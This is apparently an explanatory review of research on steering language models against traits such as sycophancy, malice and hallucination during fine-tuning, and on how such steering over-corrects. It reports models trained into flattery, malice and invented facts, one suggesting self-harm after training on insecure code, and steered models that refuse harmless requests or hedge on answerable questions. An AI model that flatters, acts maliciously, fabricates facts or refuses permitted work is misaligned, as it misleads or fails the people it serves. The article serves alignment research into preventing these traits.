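# Over-correction when language models are steered against a trait during fine-tuning

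## What is over-correction, and how is a model steered against a trait?

Over-correction happens when developers try to remove an unwanted trait from a language model and the change goes too far. A trait is a general pattern in how a model behaves. Three traits recur in the research: sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user regardless of merit), malice (usually labeled "evil" in the experiments) and hallucination (stating invented facts). In an experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, Buchan's *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that steering against sycophancy also made the model less willing to agree that the Earth is round.

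Buchan recorded the model's internal activity when it agreed with users and when it disagreed, took the difference, and added that difference to the model's activity while it wrote its replies. The difference doesn't distinguish flattery from agreement with a plain fact, so steering with it affects both.

### Fine-tuning and the traits that come with it

A language model uses a large set of numbers, called weights, to turn the text so far into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. The model predicts the tokens of each example, a loss measures how wrong the predictions are, and an optimizer adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

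The examples can be prompts paired with responses to imitate. Developers can also train on preferences, using pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. This training shifts the model toward the preferred response. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order as raw text, then examples, then preferences. Either kind of data can work against a trait, for instance by including examples in which the model corrects a mistaken user.

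Data can also teach an unwanted trait. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a small model on greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user always proposed a correct solution and the example responses praised the user before solving the problem. The data therefore taught the model to confirm whatever the user proposed as well as to solve the problems. Side effects can extend much further from the subject of the data. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, cite a model that was trained on code with deliberate security holes and then suggested self-harm in answer to an everyday lifestyle question.

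### How a persona vector is built

Steering works on a model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading and writing, rather than on its weights. A model passes each token through a stack of layers, and a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, accompanies the token from layer to layer. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes how each layer reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back in, so information about facts, grammar, tone and much else ends up in the same list.

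A list of numbers can also serve as the coordinates of a point. A trait may then correspond to a direction, so that moving the residual stream in that direction makes the model's responses show more of the trait. A persona vector is an estimate of such a direction.

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, give the recipe in detail. To get a vector for malice, they put a set of questions to the model under two kinds of system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. One kind tells the model that it is an evil assistant and adds one of five descriptions of what that involves. The other says only that it is a helpful assistant. A second model, the judge, rates every answer from 0 to 100 for malice. The researchers keep a pair of answers only if the "evil" one scores at least 50 and the other scores below 50, which throws out cases where the prompt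 failed to have its effect. They then average the activations over the tokens of each kept answer, average again over all the answers in each group, and subtract:

v = (mean activation on trait-showing responses) − (mean activation on contrasting responses)

The result is one vector for each layer. Izawa and colleagues describe the standard set-up as using only five pairs of system prompts and 20 questions, or 200 responses in all. The contrast set is the group of responses whose average researchers subtract. These responses may show the opposite of the trait or merely lack it, and that choice affects what the vector points away from.

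### Adding it and taking it away

Steering itself is one line of arithmetic. At a chosen layer, replace the residual stream h with

h′ = h + cv

where v is the persona vector and c is the steering coefficient. A positive c pushes toward the trait, a negative c pushes away from it, and a larger c in either direction pushes harder. Coefficients from different experiments do not share a common scale, because the push also depends on how long the vector is and where it goes in. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, rescale their vector to length one for training but not for use during generation, so a coefficient of 3 means different things within a single paper.

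Inference-time steering applies the formula while the model generates text. To suppress a trait, one subtracts its vector or, like Buchan, adds a vector built to point the other way. The weights don't change, so turning off the steering restores the original model.

Preventative steering applies the formula during fine-tuning, with the opposite sign. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) compare the two methods in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, using the same vectors and layers. For preventative steering, they fine-tuned each model on data full of the trait while adding the trait's vector to the residual stream, then removed the vector before testing. What the model learned this way stays in its weights, so any overshoot would too, and turning off the steering would not remove it.

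Adding a malice vector to a model's residual stream during fine-tuning can keep the model from becoming more malicious. The usual explanation is that the vector supplies a shift the weights would otherwise learn. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that malicious training examples fit best when the residual stream sits at 10 along the malice direction, and that the model starts at 2. Ordinary fine-tuning lowers the loss by changing the weights until they supply the missing 8. If the vector supplies the 8 instead, changing the weights in that direction would not lower the loss, and the model returns to 2 when the vector is removed. If the vector supplies 11, the optimizer changes the weights to subtract 3, and removing the vector leaves the model over-corrected at −1, below where it started.

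The experiments broadly fit this explanation. In Grant and colleagues' main case, fine-tuning on intensely malicious responses raised the malice rating of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model that initially shows almost no malice, to 91.7 out of 100. Adding the malice vector at a coefficient of 2 during the same training lowered the final rating to 33.3. A random vector of equal length left 98% of the malice in place, so the reduction in that experiment depended on the vector's direction and not just on the disturbance from adding a vector.

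Wang and colleagues tested both adding and subtracting a direction taken from a sparse autoencoder, rather than a persona vector. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into many components, few of them active at once. They used the component that differed most between sycophantic and independent answers. Adding this direction during generation made models more sycophantic. When they added it while fine-tuning on sycophantic responses and then removed it, the largest model gave sycophantic answers 53.5 percentage points less often than after ordinary fine-tuning. Modest subtraction during training left more sycophancy, as expected if the model compensates for the steering.

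Wang and colleagues acknowledge limits to this account. Minimizing the loss does not guarantee the result, and there is no evidence that the weights learn an exact negative copy of the vector. In their largest model, random directions at higher strengths reduced sycophancy at least as much as the chosen one, so some of the protection at high strength may come from disrupting training in general.

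Inoculation prompting applies the same idea with words instead of vectors. Developers fine-tune with a prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, then remove the prompt. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a different paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." They argue that the prompt makes the bad behavior in the data less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change more generally. In a harmless test, they trained a model on responses written in Spanish and all in capitals, with a prompt saying that the model always speaks Spanish. Without the prompt, the fine-tuned model answered in English and still often used capitals. The prompt's wording also matters. On the divisor problems, Wichers and colleagues found that telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct protected against sycophancy, while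 telling it to "respond" that way worked far less well.

### Three forms of over-correction

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) uses "over-correction" to mean that a vector makes the model disagree with everything, including true statements. That definition covers one trait and one kind of failure, and a fuller list needs three forms. The examples below illustrate these forms and are not findings.

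| Form | Sycophancy | Malice | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Past-baseline shift:** the model shows less of the trait than it did before fine-tuning | It used to praise a weak essay now and then, and no longer does | It used to suggest the odd manipulative trick for winning an argument, and no longer does | It used to invent a life story for one unknown name in five, and now does so for one in fifty |
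| **Indiscriminate suppression:** the model also withholds related behavior where that behavior is right | It will not confirm a user's correct sum | It declines to write a villain's threats for a thriller | It claims not to know the capital of France |
| **Opposite disposition:** the model consistently does the reverse of the trait | It disputes a claim because the user made it | It lectures a chess player on the feelings of the opponent | It casts doubt on every factual statement, its own included |

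The baseline is the model's level of the trait before the fine-tuning in question. A drop below it can be welcome, since many models flatter too much to begin with. It still counts as over-correction because preventative steering is meant to stop fine-tuning from adding a trait, and a model that falls below its baseline has changed in a way its developers may not have asked for or checked.

When suppression is indiscriminate, a model steered against malice may decline harmless requests, which is known as over-refusal. A model steered against hallucination may express doubt about questions it can answer correctly, or decline to answer them, which is known as over-hedging.

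A model whose agreement has been suppressed can be mistaken for one that has become contrarian, and simple arithmetic helps to tell them apart. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) includes short dialogues in which a user states a belief about 18 − 12. The model is right to disagree if the user says 5 and it answers 6, but wrong if the user says 6 and it answers 5. A contrarian model would do both, because its answer still depends on what the user said, but in reverse. A model with suppressed agreement is less ready to say yes, and might hedge, change the subject, or say no. On a test that allows only "yes" or "no", the two can look identical. A drop in agreement that the Earth is round therefore shows that steering suppressed something it should have left alone, but is not enough to show that the model has become contrarian.

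### Broken text and the floor at zero

All three forms occur in fluent, sensible text. Strong enough steering causes a different failure, in which the text itself becomes incoherent. In Buchan's experiment, more than 88% of responses remained valid at coefficients up to 2, but fewer than 68% did at 4. Grant and colleagues trained one model with the malice vector at a coefficient of 100, and it answered a question about resolving conflicts with a jumble of word fragments and programming terms.

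Standard ability tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's writing. Izawa and colleagues found that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, barely changed for most traits, even at steering strengths that had already made the model's free-form writing incoherent. Researchers therefore ask the judge for a separate coherence rating. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), this rating ranges from 0, for text that makes no sense, to 100, for a response that shows a clear understanding of the question, so a rude, contrarian reply can still score very high.

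The trait score tends to hide over-correction. In Grant and colleagues' version, the model answers 20 questions ten times each, the judge rates every answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait, and the score is the average. The lowest rating, 0, means that the trait is absent. If a user shares a mediocre business plan, a gushing reply might score 95 for sycophancy, while a fair assessment and a sneering attack would both score 0. Gibberish scores 0 too. The judge gave the jumbled output of the coefficient-100 model 0 for both malice and coherence. In the instructions printed in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, a clear refusal is labeled REFUSAL instead of getting a number, so the score doesn't capture refusals either.

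A fall in the trait score from 90 to 0 is good evidence that the trait has gone, but almost no evidence of what replaced it. The problem is worst when the original model already scores near the bottom. Grant and colleagues' starting model scored 1.6 for sycophancy before any fine-tuning, so a shift past that baseline could lower the score by less than two points, however much the model's behavior changed. Agreement rates also have a floor. Buchan's model almost never endorsed false claims such as a flat Earth even without steering, so a test that used only false claims could not have detected a general loss of agreement, and the steering would have looked precise.

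## How can training with an added trait vector push a model past its starting point?

Whether preventative steering leaves a model below its starting point depends on how large the added vector is compared with the shift the training data would produce on its own.

### A one-dimensional example

This example puts the earlier account of preventative steering into a formula. It is a simplification that treats a trait as one number, the model's position along the persona vector, and ignores everything else in the residual stream. The model starts at x, and the training responses fit best at position a. Steering adds e, and fine-tuning changes the weights so that they add a further shift, d. The loss is the squared distance from the best fit:

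loss = (x + d + e − a)²

The loss reaches its minimum of zero when x + d + e = a, so training learns

d = a − x − e

Removing the vector takes away e but leaves d in the weights. The model therefore ends at

x + d = a − e

Take a model that starts at 0 and data that fit best at 3:

| Steering (e) | Shift the weights learn (d) | Position during training | Position after removing the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
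| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | −2 | 3 | −2 |

A push of 5 leaves the model 2 below its starting point. More generally, the model overshoots whenever e is larger than a − x, the gap between the data and the original model. All three models are at 3 while the vector is in place, so nobody would see the overshoot until they removed the vector.

If the data is clean and x and a are both 0, the model ends at −e, so any positive amount of steering overshoots. Chen and Arditi (2025) came close to this case in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering* by training a model on its own responses, and the model's sycophancy and hallucination scores fell from above zero to about zero.

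The final result, a − e, doesn't depend on the starting position x. A model that already has the trait should therefore end in the same place as one that doesn't. Grant and colleagues found roughly this for malice. At each coefficient they tried on both kinds of model, steering lowered the two final scores by amounts that differed by no more than 2.8 points.

Wichers and colleagues derive almost the same formula for inoculation prompting. In their version, training changes the trait by k(a − p), where p is the level of the trait that the prompt produces before training and k is the share of the change that carries over when the prompt is absent. If k is 1 and the prompt raises the trait by e, then p = x + e, and the model again ends at a − e.

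To estimate k, they had GPT-4.1 mini write responses showing two traits at once, such as playfulness and brevity. They then fine-tuned the same model on those responses with a prompt asking for one of the traits, and rated the results for eight traits. The estimates of k stayed close to 1 and dropped a little for the largest effects. They also describe a case of "overinoculation", in which the prompt produced more of a trait than the training responses contained. In that case, the formula predicts that training will lower the trait.

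The squared loss is only a convenience, and a similar subtraction appears in training on preferences. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from a standard result: the best model under this kind of training multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward. If the reward is a combination of independent concepts, then

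log(new probability) = log(old probability) + (1/β) × (sum of the response's log scores on each concept) + constant

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behavior. Suppose that sycophancy is one of the concepts that happen to earn reward. Steering toward sycophancy makes sycophantic responses more probable from the outset, which covers that term in the sum and leaves the weights no reason to learn it. Bhalla and colleagues call this "explaining away" the concept.

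The algebra allows steering to cover more than the whole term. Researchers testing ways to stop a model from picking up formatting habits such as emoji and bold type used a scale on which 100% meant a full return to the rate before preference training. They labeled anything higher over-correction. They also propose steering against a wanted concept so that the model learns more of it. In the one-dimensional example, that corresponds to a negative e, which leaves the model above a.

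### The direction of the first push

Researchers can check one prediction from this example before training begins, when d is 0. The first training step should push the model up along the vector if x + e is below a, and down if x + e is above a. The push should therefore change direction once steering exceeds the gap.

To look for this change, Grant and colleagues measured the activation gradient in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This gradient is the list of rates at which the loss would change as each number in the residual stream rises, and reversing its signs gives the direction that would lower the loss fastest. They compared this direction with the "evil" vector using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Cosines between lists of thousands of numbers are usually close to 0, so the sign and the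 comparison with other vectors matter more than the size.

Over 200 malicious training examples, the average cosine was 0.0122 without steering, so training would have pushed the model toward malice. Adding the vector at a coefficient of 2 changed the cosine to −0.0214, a push away from malice. A random vector of the same length also created a push against itself, but didn't reverse the push toward malice. Grant and colleagues repeated the measurement for five other traits on the same model and for malice on three other models, and the steered gradient pointed away from the trait in every case.

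Training changes activations only indirectly, though, by changing weights, so the activations don't have to follow their gradient. To check whether they do, the researchers took single training steps on 100 malicious examples, with and without steering, and measured the resulting change in activations with the vector removed. At the layer where they had added the vector, steering turned the change away from malice on every example.

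The gradient also changed during training much as the example suggests. With the vector present, the cosine shrank in magnitude from −0.0226 to −0.0040 as the weights adapted to it. Measured without the vector, the cosine for the same model grew from 0.0122 to 0.0308. In the example, the unsteered model starts at a distance of a − x from the best fit and finishes at a distance of e, so a model that has overshot ends further from the data than it began.

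### Why the loss is lowest where the gradient changes sign

The point where the push changes direction should also be the point where steering fits the data best. Increasing the steering coefficient c slightly moves the residual stream a little further along v at every token. The resulting change in the total loss, L, is the sum of the changes at all the tokens:

dL/dc = Σₜ ⟨gₜ, v⟩

Here gₜ is the activation gradient at token t, and the angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. If the sum is negative, a slightly stronger vector would lower the loss; if it is positive, a slightly stronger vector would raise it. The slope is zero at the minimum, so the sum changes sign there. Beyond that point, the vector supplies more than is needed to fit the data, and training counteracts the excess.

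For malice, Grant and colleagues found the lowest loss at a coefficient of 0.75, while the average cosine changed sign between 0.5 and 0.75. These differ slightly because the average cosine weights every token equally, whereas tokens with large gradients contribute more to the loss. When they used the exact sum instead, the sign changed within 0.06 of the lowest-loss coefficient in all 44 combinations of vector, data and prompt.

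At a coefficient of 2, the malice vector raised the average loss per token from 3.703 to 3.968. This would be expected if the coefficient was large enough to overshoot. If the vector protects the model by explaining away the malice in the data, it should make the data easier to predict, but only up to a point. In the one-dimensional example, the loss starts to rise again once e exceeds the gap, and it is higher than without steering when e is more than twice the gap. The higher loss is weak evidence of overshooting on its own, however, because a random vector raised it almost as much, to 3.938.

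### Past the baseline inside, but still malicious

After training, Grant and colleagues removed the vectors and prompts and measured each model's activations along the malice vector while it processed malicious training examples. The table gives the average change from the original model.

| Training on malicious data | Change in position along the malice vector |
|---|---|
| No defense | +5.7 |
| Inoculation prompting | +2.2 |
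| Preventative steering, coefficient 2 | −7.0 |

The steered model moved past its baseline, as the example predicts for a coefficient well above 0.75. The example also roughly predicts the relative sizes of the two shifts. If the gap is 0.75, ordinary training should move the model up by 0.75, and steering at 2 should leave it 1.25 below its starting point, about 1.7 times as far in the other direction. The measured ratio was about 1.2.

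The example does not hold for behavior. A coefficient of 0.75 should have been enough to keep malice at the judge's original score of zero, but the score was 63.3 after training at a coefficient of 1 and 33.3 at a coefficient of 2. Internally, the model trained at 2 had moved past its baseline, away from malice, yet 30% of its answers to the test questions scored 50 or more for malice.

One reason may be that the position is an average over training text, which can hide what happens on particular test questions. A more basic reason is that the malice vector is only one of thousands of directions. Steering at a coefficient of 2 also changed the gradient in many other directions, and less than 8% of the total change, measured by squared size, was along the malice vector. A trait's vector can also affect other traits. The malice vector, for example, can turn the gradient against sycophancy.

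The example does not match the results for other traits. For sycophancy, the cosine was slightly negative without steering, at −0.0013. If the example applied literally, ordinary training on this data should have made the model less sycophantic, but its score rose from 1.6 to 94.2. For hallucination, the gradient changed direction at a coefficient of about 1.14, yet even a coefficient of 9 lowered the score only from 99.3 to 86.0, well above the original model's 20.4.

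Tang and colleagues also found that much of the trait remained after strong steering. Before fine-tuning, their three models scored between 4% and 34% for sycophancy and hallucination. After fine-tuning with the vector at a coefficient of 3, they scored between 27.9% and 76.4% for sycophancy and between 70.0% and 94.6% for hallucination. Tang and colleagues didn't measure gradients, so we can't tell from their results whether a coefficient of 3 was large enough to overshoot along the vector. The results do show that a coefficient that sounds large may still leave a model showing far more of the trait than it did before fine-tuning.

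A shift past the baseline along a persona vector is therefore poor evidence, by itself, that a model has become kinder, let alone that it has started to moralize.

### Forcing the gradient's direction

To test whether the gradient's change in direction helps cause the protection or only accompanies it, Grant and colleagues altered the gradient directly. At every layer and token, they took the part of the gradient that lay along the malice vector and made it point away from malice, made it point toward malice, or deleted it, leaving the rest unchanged. The table shows malice scores after one pass through the malicious data.

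| Training method | Signal unchanged | Forced away from malice | Forced toward malice | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
| Preventative steering, coefficient 2 | 23.6 | 0.4 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.2 | 0.1 | 90.7 | 1.1 |

Forcing the signal away from malice almost completely prevented the model from learning it, even without the vector or prompt as a defense. Forcing the signal toward malice overcame both defenses, and it produced a malice score of 97.7 on ordinary, harmless training data, where the score would otherwise have stayed at 0. The same manipulations along a random direction made little difference to the undefended model, so the direction of the push along the malice vector can determine whether a model learns malice.

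The last column limits that conclusion. With the signal along the vector deleted, the undefended model still reached 89.6, so it could learn malice without any direct push in that direction. This counts against the simplest account of preventative steering, in which the vector protects the model by supplying exactly the missing shift. An exact match would reduce the push along the vector to zero, and a push of zero didn't protect the model here.

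Some of the benefit of steering may therefore come from pushing past that point. In the malice experiments, every coefficient that gave strong protection was well above the one at which the gradient changed direction. If this holds more widely, developers may have to accept some overshoot along the vector to get full protection. However, deleting the signal during preventative steering raised the malice score from 23.6 to 43.2, less than half the undefended score, so much of the protection came from something else.

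The manipulations also damaged the models. Forcing the undefended model toward malice lowered its coherence rating from 89.4 to 31.0, so its malice score of 96.1 is based partly on badly broken text. Forcing it away from malice did less damage over a single pass, leaving coherence at 81.8. But over three passes, the loss fell to 2.03 and then climbed to 7.61, and coherence dropped to 0.

Under ordinary preventative steering, the model's position along the vector moved from −22.8 to −30.2 and settled there. Only the differences are meaningful, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Under three passes of forcing the sign, the position moved from −22.8 to −859.8. Ordinary training corrects itself because the push fades as the model approaches the best fit and would reverse if the model went too far. Forcing the sign removes that correction, so every step pushes the same way and the model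 never settles.

An oversized vector causes the same collapse in a different way. The push can still fade, but the position that would balance the vector is so far from the model's normal range that the model can no longer produce sensible text there. At a coefficient of 100, the model ended at −862.0. Grant and colleagues call the resulting malice score of zero under sustained forcing "'defense' by destruction".

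They use these experiments to establish the direction of the effect, not its size, because one pass isn't comparable with the three in their main experiments. They also caution that the gradient shift is only one causal part of preventative steering and doesn't fully explain how either defense works.

### How inoculation prompting differs

Inoculation prompting fits the idea of explaining away better than preventative steering does. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, prompts asking for malice lowered the average loss on malicious data from 3.703 to 3.358 and brought the cosine along the malice vector close to zero (0.0023). When the researchers added the malice vector to these prompts, the coefficient with the lowest loss fell from 0.75 to 0.25, apparently because the prompts had already supplied much of the shift.

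But inoculation prompting isn't just a gentler form of steering along the same direction. Deleting the signal along the malice vector had almost no effect on the prompts' protection (see the table above). Prompts also change the gradient in a more spread-out way, with the largest component accounting for 38.9% of the change, compared with 65.2% for preventative steering. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the steering vector shifted the cosine about seven times as far as the prompt did, but the final malice score was 55.8 with steering and 0.9 with the prompt.

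Grant and colleagues also turned the inoculation prompts into vectors. They measured how the prompts changed the model's activations at each layer, averaged the changes, and added the averages at all 28 layers during fine-tuning. This protected the model, with a malice score of 13.0 compared with 31.6 for the prompts themselves. But the gradients from training with the vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.428 with those from inoculation prompting, compared with 0.665 for gradients from undefended training. Adding the full change at every layer may have compounded the change, so vectors constructed differently could match inoculation prompting more closely.

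Prompts may be less prone to overshoot because their effect depends on the model and the text, whereas a vector adds the same amount to every token, even where fitting the data doesn't require it. A prompt changes what text the model predicts next, so it has little effect once the model already predicts malicious responses. That would also explain why Grant and colleagues found that prompts removed much less of an already learned trait than vectors did.

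Prompts can still suppress more than developers intend. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on responses that were both empathetic and playful, prompting it to be playful so that it would learn only the empathy, but it learned neither trait. They suggest that playful responses tend to be empathetic too, so the prompt had already produced much of the empathy they wanted the model to learn.

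## Do preventatively steered models end up below their original trait level?

Preventatively steered models sometimes end up below their original level of a trait, mostly when the training data does little to increase it. When the data is full of the trait, they usually end up above their original level because the steering blocks only part of the increase, which is called under-correction.

### Steering on clean data

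Chen and Arditi fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three sets of medical answers, adding persona vectors at every layer and trying a range of coefficients. One set contained mistakes that tend to bring out malice, sycophancy and hallucination. Of the two clean sets, one contained normal medical answers and the other contained answers the model had written itself.

Without steering, neither clean dataset made the model develop any of the three traits. With steering, the sycophancy and hallucination scores fell from above zero to about zero. The malice score was already close to zero and stayed there.

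Sycophancy and hallucination scores both ended below the original model's, so these falls are past-baseline shifts, as the one-dimensional example predicts for clean data. The vector is fairly clearly the cause, because the model was trained on its own answers. It already predicts those about as well as it can, so training on them without the vector would change it little.

Hallucination probably fell much more than sycophancy, because in tests by Grant and colleagues this model started at about 20 for hallucination but close to 0 for sycophancy.

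Neither fall shows that the model acquired an opposite disposition, because a score of 0 doesn't show what replaced the trait. A model could score 0 for hallucination by answering carefully or by replying "I don't know" to every test question. The malice score was already at its minimum, so it couldn't have shown even a shift past the baseline.

Chen and Arditi also found almost no change on MMLU and concluded that steering on clean data is unlikely to harm performance, at least by that measure. But MMLU is multiple-choice, so a model has little opportunity to hedge and no user to contradict.

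### Steering on data full of the trait

Tang and colleagues steered models while training them on data that strongly induces sycophancy or hallucination, and the models mostly stayed well above their original trait levels. They added each vector at one layer and raised the coefficient from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25. Without steering, fine-tuning raised the trait scores from 4–34 to 89–100. The table gives the scores after steering at a coefficient of 3.

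| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.8 | 77.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 27.9 | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 76.4 | 70.0 |

Five of the six scores are well above 34, the highest score of any original model. The sixth, Llama's 27.9 for sycophancy, is within the range of the original scores, so that model may have come close to its starting level.

Weak vectors are an unlikely explanation. When Tang and colleagues subtracted the same vectors from the original models during generation, the trait scores fell below 6, although Llama's coherence dropped to 40 when they steered it strongly against hallucination. Preventative steering was more difficult because it had to counteract training that would otherwise have raised the scores to 89 or more.

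These figures come from single training runs and have no confidence intervals. Tang and colleagues chose the layers for the 14B model by scaling up from the 7B model instead of testing several, so a poor choice may have contributed to its high sycophancy score.

A larger steering coefficient can bring sycophancy down nearly to its original level. When Grant and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on sycophantic responses, its final sycophancy score was 37.2 with a coefficient of 2 and 3.2 with a coefficient of 9, slightly above the original 1.6.

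Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, compared preventative steering with a method that replaces the vector with a small set of extra weights trained to produce the unwanted trait. They ran nine experiments on data that taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together. They tried preventative steering at a single layer with coefficients of 1 and 5, and kept 5 because it worked better. Even so, steering did not reduce sycophancy in Gemma-2-27b, a model without instruction training.

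Their averages can't reveal a past-baseline shift, however. In each experiment, they put the unwanted trait on a common scale:

(score after steering − original score) / (score after unsteered training − original score)

Riché and colleagues then replaced anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. Suppose the original model scores 20 and unsteered training takes it to 100. A steered model that scores 60 gets 0.5, and one that returns to 20 gets 0. A model that drops to 5 would get about −0.19, which becomes 0. They limited the scale so that one extreme result couldn't dominate an average, which is reasonable when comparing defenses. But they also used this scale to pick the best steering vector in four of the experiments, so it would not have penalized a vector for pushing the trait below its original level.

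### Optimism

The best evidence that steering can push a model below its original trait level, even when the training data shows the trait, comes from optimism, which few developers would want to remove. In Grant and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 77.7 out of 100 for optimism before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 1,000 optimistic responses raised the score to 88.7. When the optimism vector was added at one layer during the same training, with a coefficient of 2, the model scored 67.5, about 10 points below its original score.

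The drop of about 10 points from the original is much larger than the standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3, though these reflect variation among responses, not between training runs. The steered model's coherence was 98.3, so broken text doesn't explain the drop. Grant and colleagues also took the model that had reached 88.7 without steering and trained it again on the same data, this time with the vector. It finished at 72.1, again below the original 77.7. Inoculation prompting from the start left the score at 78.5, so it did not overshoot.

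Optimism is a useful trait to test here because its original score is far from zero, so the judge's score can rise or fall. The result also shows that a model can end up below its original trait level without taking on the opposite disposition. An average of 67.5 could include some gloomy answers, but a consistently pessimistic model could not score that high.

### Removing a trait the model has already learned

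Grant and colleagues also tested whether steering can remove a trait learned in earlier training. They took the Qwen model that scored 91.7 for malice after ordinary fine-tuning and trained it again on the same malicious responses, with or without a defense.

| Second round of training | Malice score relative to undefended training |
|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | −0.7 |
| Preventative steering, coefficient 0.5 | −8.9 |
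| Preventative steering, coefficient 2 | −61.0 |
| Preventative steering, coefficient 9 | −88.4 |

Training on malicious responses left the model's malice score at 91.4 without steering and at about 3 with steering at a coefficient of 9.

The model ended far below its malice level just before the second round, but still above the original Qwen model, which scores 0. Whether it went past its baseline therefore depends on which of these levels counts as the baseline. A developer repairing a damaged model needs to push malice well below its current level, but a developer who only wants to preserve a healthy model needs to avoid such a push.

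Steering worked at least as well on a milder case. A model that began the second round at 34.3 finished at 2.1 with steering at a coefficient of 2, compared with 30.3 without a defense. Inoculation prompting did a little better here than on the intensely malicious model, but only when the researchers used one fixed prompt throughout. The final score averaged 25.5 across six fixed prompts, each used alone, and was 29.9 when they drew each example's prompt at random from a set of three.

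Steering also reduced a learned habit of talking like a pirate from 87.9 to 12.9, and one of writing in capitals from 97.8 to 25.1. It did not reduce hallucination the model had already learned.

### What the trait scores leave out

None of these researchers tested whether their steered models still agreed with true claims or complied with harmless requests. Tang and colleagues measured refusals, but only of harmful requests. The trait scores are therefore evidence about whether models moved past their original trait level, but they give very little evidence about whether the models suppressed behavior indiscriminately or, except in the case of optimism, developed the opposite trait.

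This gap affects the under-corrected models too. A model that still flatters users in 60% of cases might dispute correct statements in some of the other 40%, and it would have the same average sycophancy score as a model that was fair in all of that 40%. A high score rules out a consistent reversal of the trait but not occasional over-correction.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once.

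| Experiment | Layers steered | Coefficients | Training data | Final level compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Arditi | All | A range | Clean medical answers | Lower for sycophancy and hallucination; malice already near 0 |
| Tang and colleagues | One | 0 to 3 | Full of sycophancy or hallucination | Higher in at least five of six cases |
| Grant and colleagues, malice, sycophancy and hallucination | One | Up to 9 | Full of the trait | Higher |
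| Grant and colleagues, optimism | One | 2 | Full of the trait | Lower |
| Riché and colleagues | One | 1 and 5 | A wanted and an unwanted trait together | Averages cannot fall below the original |

The training data is the most likely explanation. Clean data gives the vector nothing to offset, so even modest steering should overshoot, while data full of sycophancy produces a large increase to offset. The optimism result fits this explanation. Unsteered training raised optimism by only 11 points, compared with about 92 for malice, and the same coefficient at the same layer overshot for optimism but fell well short for malice. However, the two traits have different vectors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how much training raised each trait.

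Steering every layer may also matter, because the effect can compound from one layer to the next. In Chen and Arditi's experiment on teaching new facts, all-layer steering at a coefficient of 1.25 returned hallucination to its original level. Grant and colleagues steered the same model at one layer and did not get close to that level even at a coefficient of 9, but they used different training data. Their own all-layer run against malice used vectors built from prompts, so it can't be compared directly with their single-layer runs. None of these studies varied only the number of layers.

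The range of coefficients could account for much of the remaining sycophancy in Tang and colleagues' models, since Grant and colleagues got close to the original level only with coefficients well above 3. It doesn't explain hallucination well, because hallucination stayed high even at a coefficient of 9. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, steering at a coefficient of 3 lowered hallucination only from 99.2 to 98.5, while inoculation prompting lowered it to 56.3. Hallucination seems to be especially hard to block with a vector at a single layer. The choice of layer may also matter. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Tang and colleagues got a lower hallucination score at layer 16 with a coefficient of 3 than Grant and colleagues got at layer 20 with a coefficient of 9.

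Test conditions can also shift the scores. Grant and colleagues trained and tested their models with the system prompt "You are an LLM chatbot." When they switched to Qwen's default system prompt for testing, the malice score of the model steered at a coefficient of 2 fell from 33.3 to 4.8, while the undefended model's score fell by only 6.7 points. A model can look badly under-corrected under one system prompt and almost fully corrected under another. Scores also vary with the judge. On a shared set of 3,200 responses, their judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave trait scores 9.9 points below the median of the four judge models they compared. Comparisons between a steered model and its original are safest when both are tested with the same system prompt and scored by the same judge.

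Steering a single layer on clean data would directly separate the effects of data and layers. Grant and colleagues did this for malice, but the score was 0 with and without steering, so the test could not have detected a drop. Hallucination and optimism both start well above 0 in the same model. If steering one layer on clean data lowered either score, that would show that the kind of shift Chen and Arditi found does not require steering every layer.

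## What happens to behavior as the steering coefficient grows?

As the steering coefficient grows, behavior sometimes moves past neutral to the opposite of the trait. It can also level off, reverse direction, or collapse into nonsense. Of these outcomes, only collapse happens reliably when the coefficient is large enough.

The evidence comes from inference-time steering, where researchers can try many coefficients on one model without retraining it. This evidence shows how behavior depends on a model's position along a vector, but not how far training would move the model, because the weights adapt to the vector during training and can keep shifting until the model collapses. Preventative steering can leave the finished model shifted away from the trait, so the closest comparison is subtracting the vector at inference time.

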